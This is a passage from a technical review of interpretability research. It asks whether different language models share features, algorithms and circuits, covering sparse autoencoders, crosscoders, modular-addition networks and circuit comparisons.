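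Suppose a text has ten tokens and a feature in model A is active on the second, fifth and ninth. A feature in model B active on the same three tokens, but twice as strongly, has a correlation of 1 with it, because correlation does not depend on scale. A feature in model B active on the second, fifth and seventh has a correlation of 0.52. The procedure works only if both models split text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons between model families.

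Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to eight pairs of models, including two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They wanted to know whether paired features are both active on the same tokens and arranged in the same way.

They used two scores that are unaffected by rotation. SVCCA reduces each model's feature directions to the main ways they vary, finds combinations of these that correlate across the paired features, and averages the correlations. RSA correlates the distances between features in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Middle layers generally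 had the highest scores, and the first layer of each model had no significant similarity to any layer of the other.

Features for related concepts were often arranged similarly across models too. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same features. For 228 features about time, the score was 0.59, compared with 0.05 for random pairings. In a comparison of two Gemma generations, the score for features about countries was 0.39, and the difference from random pairings wasn't statistically significant.

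These scores cover only the feature pairs that Lan and colleagues kept after filtering, so they don't measure the share of features that two models have in common. The team dropped pairs whose features were most active on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features matched the same one. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs survived, but only 7 per cent did for Llama. The random pairings also use the surviving features, so filtering alone can't explain the whole gap between their scores and those of the matched pairs. But a score of 0.70 describes the arrangement of a minority of features, which the team selected partly because they appeared to match.

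Two models can have features that are active at the same times but arranged differently. In some layers, paired features had an average correlation of about 0.6, but their SVCCA score, which measures how similarly they are arranged, was only about 0.03. A researcher could then recognise the features in both models but couldn't use one simple map to translate directions from one model to the other.

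### Two dictionaries for one model

The main difficulty is that autoencoders don't reliably find the same features even in a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the seed that set their starting weights.

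Both dictionaries describe the same model, so their directions share the same axes and a researcher can compare them directly. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing of features between the dictionaries with the highest average similarity. They ran it separately on the detecting vectors and the writing vectors. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

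Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

A feature without a close match could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it from the second autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that autoencoder might never have learned that the model represented country names in legal citations.

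If two autoencoders trained on the same model match on only 42 per cent of features, two models with identical features could also show a match of only 42 per cent. An unmatched feature may be absent from the second model, or the second autoencoder may have missed it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also train two autoencoders on each model, as Wang and colleagues did for one of their models.

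Even when many of their features match, two models may have different rare features. Suppose two models have exactly the same features, and an autoencoder finds each common feature 95 per cent of the time and each rare one 20 per cent of the time. Then 95 per cent of the common features found in one model will have a match in the other, but only 20 per cent of the rare ones will. Most of the matched features would be common ones, and the list would look almost the same if the two models' rare features were completely different.

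Autoencoders trained on two different models could make the same mistake. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that, in a toy model with five features, an autoencoder limited to too few active features blends features that tend to occur together. Two models trained on similar text would share many of the same correlations between features, so their autoencoders might produce matching blends that don't correspond to any single feature in either model.

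### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features to the dictionary and as they let more features be active at once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that longer training raised the overlap, but only up to a point. They trained autoencoders on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8 per cent.

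*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) proposes making agreement an explicit goal. It recommends that researchers report a score for how closely the matched features of two autoencoder training runs agree. A score near 1 means that the runs found almost the same dictionary. The score would at least show readers how much of a mismatch between models could come from the autoencoders.

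Some types of autoencoder are also more stable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this by training many autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. The table gives some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 features. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features active at each token, a ReLU autoencoder has a penalty on total activity, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature.

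| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU autoencoder is the most stable, but it needs almost three times as many active features as the smaller TopK autoencoder to explain about as much of the variance. JumpReLU seems to offer a better tradeoff, since it matches the larger TopK autoencoder's reconstruction with slightly more active features and a third as many unstable features.

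Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This method takes a lot of compute because it requires training several autoencoders on every layer of interest. The dictionary is more repeatable partly because it leaves out the features that are hardest to find, which doesn't help a researcher looking for one of them.

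The unstable features may be less arbitrary than they seem, because those from different runs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same region of the space. If twenty features all lie in one plane, an autoencoder can describe the plane with many different sets of directions, and each seed may produce a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, and those in the plane recurred in about a quarter of runs. This suggests that two models might share a region of related features even when no single feature in that region has a match, though the team acknowledges that the example doesn't prove unstable features in GPT-2 arise in the same way.

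As a control, the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable features largely disappeared, so stability seems to depend on something the model learned. Automatically written descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a feature with a convincing description may not reflect anything the model learned.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, recount, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For a text *x*, the crosscoder computes one set of feature activations *fⱼ*(*x*) and uses it to reconstruct the activations of both models:

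*h*ᴬ(*x*) ≈ *b*ᴬ + Σ *fⱼ*(*x*) *dⱼ*ᴬ

*h*ᴮ(*x*) ≈ *b*ᴮ + Σ *fⱼ*(*x*) *dⱼ*ᴮ

Each feature therefore has two directions, one in each model's space, and the spaces need not have the same axes or even the same number of dimensions. In the original version, training minimises

error in A + error in B + *λ* Σ *fⱼ*(*x*) (‖*dⱼ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dⱼ*ᴮ‖)

where ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that helps to reconstruct only model B has no use for a direction in A, so training should shrink that direction to nothing. Researchers can then sort features by their relative length,

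½ [ 1 + (‖*dⱼ*ᴮ‖ − ‖*dⱼ*ᴬ‖) / max(‖*dⱼ*ᴬ‖, ‖*dⱼ*ᴮ‖) ]

which is 0 for a feature found only in A, 0.5 for one of equal length in both, and 1 for one found only in B.

Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive, for example by shrinking a weak direction to zero. If a feature's activation is 1 and its direction has true length *c* in a model, the crosscoder chooses the length *d* that minimises (*c* − *d*)² + *λd*. This is *c* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 1, a true length of 2 in model B becomes 1.5, but a true length of 0.4 in model A becomes 0, so the feature appears to belong to B alone.

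The other way is by splitting a shared feature in two. One shared feature with an activation of 1 and a length of 1 in each model adds 2*λ* to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add *λ* each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the crosscoder from listing one concept twice, once as exclusive to A and once as exclusive to B.

To test for both problems, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed exclusive to one model and calculated what multiple of it best explained the other model's activations. A multiple near zero means the feature is exclusive. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, where the original crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of these labels were wrong or doubtful.

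They replaced the penalty with a fixed budget of active features for each batch of text. The budget doesn't penalize a direction's length, and a concept listed twice uses two places in it instead of one. This change almost eliminated both problems. Most of the remaining features exclusive to the chat model were easy to interpret, and several had to do with refusing requests.

### Crosscoders across model families

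Base and chat versions of one model are an easy case, because the chat model starts from the base model's weights. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different families. They trained crosscoders on two pairs of models, Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the researchers first had to line up stretches that covered the same words.

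Jiralerspong and Bricken were concerned about the opposite bias. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces two errors at once, so a crosscoder tends to learn shared features first and may miss exclusive ones. This is compatible with the findings of Minder and colleagues, since the same crosscoder can label some shared features as exclusive and also miss truly exclusive ones. To counter the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, this helped the crosscoder find more of the exclusive features but also produced more false alarms.

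The shared part of the dictionary gives some direct evidence that the families have features in common. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They selected the shared features closest to it, averaged those features' Qwen directions, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen then flattered users in much the same way. No single feature in the dictionary was close to the original direction, so the transfer depended on a group of shared features matching across the two models.

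Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in the part reserved for Qwen that controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they reversed it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. A feature reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority, and one in gpt-oss-20b controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering Llama with the Qwen feature, or Qwen with the Llama feature, had almost no effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no matching direction that a linear map could find, so Llama may still have the concept of agreeing with the Party.

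Their results don't measure how much the families share. The researchers chose the reserved share, 5 per cent, and most of the features in it didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The seed and the size of the reserved share also affected what they found. The broad feature for Party positions appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan's status appeared in only two or three.

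In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One model had ordinary feed-forward layers and the other had a mixture of experts. They classed 82 per cent of the features in their final crosscoder as shared, 14 per cent as exclusive to the ordinary model and 4 per cent as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

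The count is hard to trust. The axes of separately trained models are arbitrary, so one would expect the same feature to point in unrelated directions in each. Yet when an earlier version of the researchers' crosscoder found many shared features whose directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, they took this as a sign that it overstated the sharing. Their correction forced a chosen set of features to have the same direction in both models, which is an odd requirement when the axes are arbitrary. They also counted a feature as shared even if its vector was more than 1.5 times as long in one model as in the other.

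### Common and rare features

The features that recur most reliably represent whole words, grammatical roles, and broad topics such as time, people and emotions. Single-word neurons form the largest family in the seed comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, and topics account for many of the pairs that Lan and colleagues matched. Within GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features range from single words to general concepts, while unstable ones more often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones.

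Stable features also contribute more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features hurt its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A researcher who can recover only the stable features therefore has most of what the model uses to predict ordinary text.

It is much less clear whether rare features recur. Stable features in GPT-2 were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, which suggests that rarer features are harder to find again. But frequency doesn't fully explain which features recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the features active least often were missing from every other dictionary, yet many features without a match were active more often than features found in all nine. Universal neurons are also active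 less often than other neurons in the same layer.

Those results about autoencoder features all come from repeated runs on one model. Comparisons between models have used too little text to reveal much about rare features. Lan and colleagues ran 22,500 tokens through the Gemma models. A feature active on 0.18 per cent of tokens would be active about 40 times in that sample, which may be enough to find its partner. A feature active once in 100,000 tokens would probably not appear. A feature that responds to an unusual kind of request, such as one for help with a particular weapon, could easily be that rare. Researchers don't yet know whether a second model has counterparts to such features, or whether their tools would find them.

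## Whether models solve a task by the same algorithm

Two models with the same features may still use them differently, as the versions of the two-neuron network do. To find out whether models share an algorithm, researchers have to trace the steps from input to answer. They have come closest to doing this in tiny networks trained on arithmetic, where they can check a proposed algorithm against every possible input.

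### The clock and the pizza

On a 12-hour dial, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. This is modular addition, in which the count starts again once it passes the highest number. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. In the networks they examined most closely, training had arranged the vectors for the numbers in circles, like the hours on a dial, but the networks seemed to use these circles in two different ways.

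The clock method rotates one direction by the other. At 30° per hour, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it has to use formulas such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This means multiplying a number from one input by a number from the other. ReLU neurons aren't well suited to that. An attention head can do it, because its attention weights depend on the tokens and multiply the values it copies.

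The pizza method averages the two directions. The point midway between 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, halfway out from the centre. For 12 and 2, which also add up to 2, the midpoint lies towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. This takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

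The pizza method fails for opposite hours. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. The midpoints of 10 and 4 and of 8 and 2 are there too, although the three sums are 12, 2 and 10. The clock method has no such trouble, as the scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer *c* show:

clock: cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

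Here θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30° on the dial. For 9 and 5, the clock method gives a score of 1 to the right answer, 2, and 0.87 to its neighbour, 3. The pizza method halves both scores, to 0.5 and 0.43. For 9 and 3, it scores every answer 0.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each of three circles, while the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent. The pizza method works poorly for numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle, so the network used several circles with the numbers in different orders, which placed such pairs closer together on another circle. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, while a clock network got every sum right with three.

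Two changes to the design switched networks from one method to the other. The researchers replaced each head's table of attention weights, *M*, with

α*M* + (1 − α)*J*

where *J* is a table of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 every token gets the same weight whatever it is. Networks with a low α learned the pizza method and networks with a high α learned the clock method, with a sharp transition between them. The other change was to the network's width. Wider networks needed a higher α before they learned the clock method, perhaps because extra width strengthens the feed-forward layer more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary may have combined the two methods.

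These networks all answered perfectly, so nobody could have told from their accuracy which method they used. The two methods also don't account for many of the networks. By the paper's fairly strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had vectors arranged in circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The rest had vectors arranged in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks unexplained.

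### Other kinds of arithmetic

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks. Mathematicians call a set of elements a group if it has a suitable rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of seven groups, and proposed one algorithm for all of them:

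1. Look up a matrix for each of the two elements.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the right answer.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix, and score the candidate by the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when the two matrices cancel out, which happens for the right answer.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the clock method. Each group has a limited number of basic sets of matrices that work, and a network can use one set or combine several.

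Chughtai and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on each group from four seeds, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But different networks used different sets of matrices. Across 50 seeds for the shuffles of five objects, most networks used two sets and some used more. The most common were a set of single numbers and a set of four-by-four matrices, and no network learned the set of six-by-six matrices. Simplicity didn't fully predict which sets a network learned, and transformers tended to learn fewer sets than fully connected networks. The team took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. A researcher who knew the algorithm would have a short list of sets to check in each new network, but couldn't predict which of them it used.

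Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then reported a different algorithm for the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied fully connected networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects, and found neurons that respond to cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, all the shuffles that send the first object to third place form one block. In this account, the networks narrow down the answer by identifying which blocks contain it, without multiplying any matrices.

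The coset account also has a gap. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), neurons that respond to cosets guarantee perfect accuracy only under several further conditions, and Stander and colleagues didn't explicitly check how fully their networks met those conditions. Both teams studied networks with a single hidden layer on a task that mathematicians understand completely, and they still disagreed about the algorithm. Their disagreement is a reason for caution when researchers report that two language models use different algorithms.

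### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem works on the 12-hour dial because 12 is 3 times 4. When 9 and 5 are divided by 3, they leave remainders of 0 and 2, so their sum must leave 2. When they are divided by 4, each leaves 1, so the sum must again leave 2. The only hour on the dial that leaves 2 in both cases is 2 o'clock. Hours that share a remainder, such as 2, 5, 8 and 11, which all leave 2 when divided by 3, form a coset.

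With 59 numbers this can't work, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use approximate cosets instead. Each neuron follows a wave of some frequency as the inputs change, and it is active when the answer is in a band of numbers that are close together on the circle for that frequency. Each band contains many numbers, but the right answer stands out when the network adds up the signals from several frequencies. The team proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and the number that trained networks used grew at about that rate. In networks with one to four layers, the team could also replace neurons with fitted waves and keep full accuracy over a wide range of training settings, though later transformer layers needed more complicated waves. With 66 numbers, which do allow exact cosets,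 networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them.

This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' findings. McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm a template and accept that quite different circuits, clock or pizza, could implement it, much as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store their lists differently. They also suggest that the template would cover the coset neurons found for shuffles, and perhaps every group, but they haven't tested it on the many groups between modular addition and shuffling.

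*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, makes a stronger claim. The team took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. Under the clock method, these inputs should trace the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as the pizza method predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The team concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

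If so, the best-known counterexample to universality is much weaker. But Zhong and colleagues measured a clear difference in outputs. On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between the two inputs, their example of a pizza network was at 0.17 and their clock network at 0.85. A shared disc at one stage doesn't by itself explain that difference. Design also still mattered in the later experiments. A network that received its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) rather than a disc.

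Much of this disagreement is about how coarsely to describe an algorithm.

| Description of what the network does | Do trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Adds two numbers and wraps round | Yes, since they all give the right answers |
| Combines bands at several frequencies until one answer stands out | Yes, in the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Rotates one direction by the other, or averages the two | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
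| Uses a particular set of frequencies | No, the set varies with the seed |

The right row depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict the sums for which a network's output will be least confident needs to know whether the network averages directions, because opposite numbers are a problem only if it does. Someone examining a new network for the first time could learn a lot from the second row, which indicates what to look for. A claim that an algorithm is universal therefore means little unless it specifies a level of description.

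### Circuits in language models

A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers look for a circuit that carries out one narrow task. They typically search for a small set of attention heads, feed-forward layers and connections that preserves most of the model's performance on the task when the activations everywhere else are replaced with those from a different prompt.

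Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. One of their four tasks was the name task about Mary and John that Merullo and colleagues had used. The others were to choose a pronoun of the right gender, a year that comes after a given one, and a verb that agrees with its subject. For each model they kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

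The components appeared at about the same point in training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, emerged after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. Later in training, individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and other heads began performing it, but the algorithm for the name task stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components.

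This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to study a small model in place of a large one, but it covers only one family and simple tasks that even small models can do. The detailed evidence about the algorithm comes mostly from the name task. One detail suggests that the algorithm differs in GPT-2. Both families have copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat. These heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong one.

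*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 workshop paper, supports the same conclusion in newer models. It compares the circuits that models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters use for numerical comparison. Qwen models of every size had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads add the relevant information to the residual stream. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. So circuits seem to carry over more easily within a family than between families. However, the families differ in where the computation happens, and they might still follow the same steps.

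A preprint from January 2026 offers what looks like a direct measurement. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82 per cent similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The number is the share of connections that two circuits have in common:

similarity = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either

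There are several reasons not to rely on it. The paper's table gives 68 to 82 per cent for modular arithmetic, and the 52 per cent figure is only for a test of pronoun resolution. The highest value compares two sizes of Llama, not two model families. The circuits leave out attention heads. The researchers matched features by how their activations correlate, but they gave no chance level and did no second run on the same model to show how much two circuits differ for reasons unrelated to the model. They report how much of each model's accuracy its circuit preserves but not the accuracy itself, so it isn't clear that GPT-2 could do the arithmetic. They also say an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small took four hours, which is hard to believe because the dictionary has 6,144 features and each one doubles the number of candidate circuits. Their code is available only on request.

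Better evidence for shared circuits comes from image models. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained one dictionary of features across all the layers of two large vision models, much as a crosscoder does for a single layer. For each class of image, such as "rabbit", they found the circuit in each model and kept the features that appeared in both circuits. In both models, a few hundred shared features recovered 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, so the models weighted some shared concepts differently.

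The team also transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model further. This is stronger evidence than the percentages, because a dictionary trained jointly on two models may be biased towards what they share, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found with crosscoders, whereas a transfer either works or doesn't. It is unknown whether language models would give similar results, and there may be fewer ways to recognise a rabbit than to complete a sentence.

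### Several mechanisms for one task

All of these comparisons take for granted that each model has one way of doing the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, checked this assumption inside single models. They made 32 variants of four tasks, which were the name task, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. The variants kept the task the same but changed the wording, the subject matter or the complexity, for example by putting three people in a sentence instead of two. The researchers found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants in the same model. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

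faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

The three terms measure how strongly the right answer beats a wrong one with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the full model intact. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

The researchers tested 136 pairs of task variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Others may have been small, since the researchers counted any shortfall greater than sampling noise as a failure. The exception was repeated sequences, the task associated with induction heads, where circuits transferred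 both ways in all nine pairs.

High faithfulness doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched Llama for one circuit using an equal mix of sums and box questions, they found a circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums, so the search on the mix had joined two mechanisms.

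This makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Suppose one team studies Llama with two-person sentences, another studies Qwen with three-person sentences, and they find different circuits. The difference might be due to the sentences, because the same change can produce different circuits within one model. Two models might also have the same pair of mechanisms but use them on different examples, and then an averaged circuit would make the models look less alike than they are. A fair comparison requires using the same prompts in both models and measuring how much circuits vary between prompts within each.

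Even within one model, the share of connections that two circuits have in common, which Uddin and colleagues relied on, is a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another variant. The typical overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter most for each, then finding one circuit per group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two variants without labels. In the less clear-cut pairs, the groups weren't consistently better than random ones.

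### When several explanations fit

Even with a single prompt and a single mechanism, a search for a circuit may have more than one right answer. Suppose a model has two heads that each copy the right name, and either is enough. A circuit with either head reproduces the behaviour, and the two circuits may have no heads in common. If the search picks the first head in one model and the second in an identical model, the two models will appear to use different circuits. Rai and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found circuits with little overlap supporting the same task in language models.

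Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can single it out. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable. Researchers who start with a circuit and try to interpret it can find several algorithms that fit, and those who start with an algorithm and look for it in the model can find several circuits that fit. The dispute over matrices and cosets may be an example of this problem.

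The problem weakens evidence that two models use different algorithms more than evidence that they use the same one. If researchers find different circuits in two models, they may have found two of several valid circuits that both models contain. Matching circuits are harder to attribute to chance, though an arbitrary choice in the search method could bias both results the same way. As with sparse autoencoders, comparing models requires running the method several times on each one.

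### A test that doesn't need the algorithm

Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by asking the narrower question of whether two models share an algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. They call a model an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the model. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Nobody can list every implementation, so their test uses a sample. It starts from the idea that changing components outside a model's circuit should leave its algorithm intact. The test then goes as follows:

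1. Make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task.
2. Check whether the first model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second model. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat both checks many times.

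If the models share an algorithm, the second model should be just another implementation of it, and a model's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time. If *p* is the proportion of checks in which a model's own variant is closer, the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |2*p* − 1|

The score is 1 when *p* is one half, 0.5 when a model's own variant wins three quarters of the time, and 0 when that variant always wins.

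Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two count the numbers to look for duplicates. Across 100 variants of each, pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect partial similarity, which is useful because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the level of description.

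Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the earlier finding that each family has its own circuit for the task. Some pairs across the families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest that similar name-mover heads might be the reason. They argue from these results that a researcher can learn how Pythia-2.8B does the name task by studying only Pythia-160M, which is about one eighteenth of the size.

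That would save work, but the test requires knowing which components play no part in the task. For the name task, Sun and Toneva got this from the circuits that Tigges and Merullo and their colleagues had already found. In a model that nobody has studied, someone would first have to find a circuit, and if they found only one of two interchangeable heads, they would wrongly class the other as irrelevant. The definition also doesn't settle how finely to describe an algorithm. Sun and Toneva include a chosen level of detail in their definition of an interpretation, because they found that leaving it out gives absurd results.

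## Whether models divide into separable modules

Finding the same features or algorithm in two models saves researchers little work if they can't study one part of a model separately from the rest. Premise 3 is that they can, which depends on how modular each model is.

Modularity can be structural or functional. A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if removing a group impairs one ability but leaves the others intact.

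A network can have either property without the other. Suppose a network has to output both the sum and the difference of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One half processes *a*, the other half processes *b*, and the two connect only at the output layer, which adds and subtracts their results. The structure is very modular, but removing either half ruins both answers. Now suppose another network has one group of ReLU neurons that is active on French text and another that is active on arithmetic, with strong negative weights between them, so that each group keeps the other at zero when it is active. These connections can be as strong as those inside the groups. But the arithmetic group is already inactive on French text, so removing it takes away only the network's ability to do arithmetic.

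Designers divide a model into layers, attention heads and experts, but these parts needn't do separate jobs. Training may produce units that span them, such as a feature spread over hundreds of neurons or a circuit with heads in several layers.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested for structural modularity in image classifiers. They ignored the signs of the weights and looked for groups of neurons, *X*₁ to *Xₖ*, with a low value of

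n-cut = Σ *W*(*Xᵢ*) / vol(*Xᵢ*)

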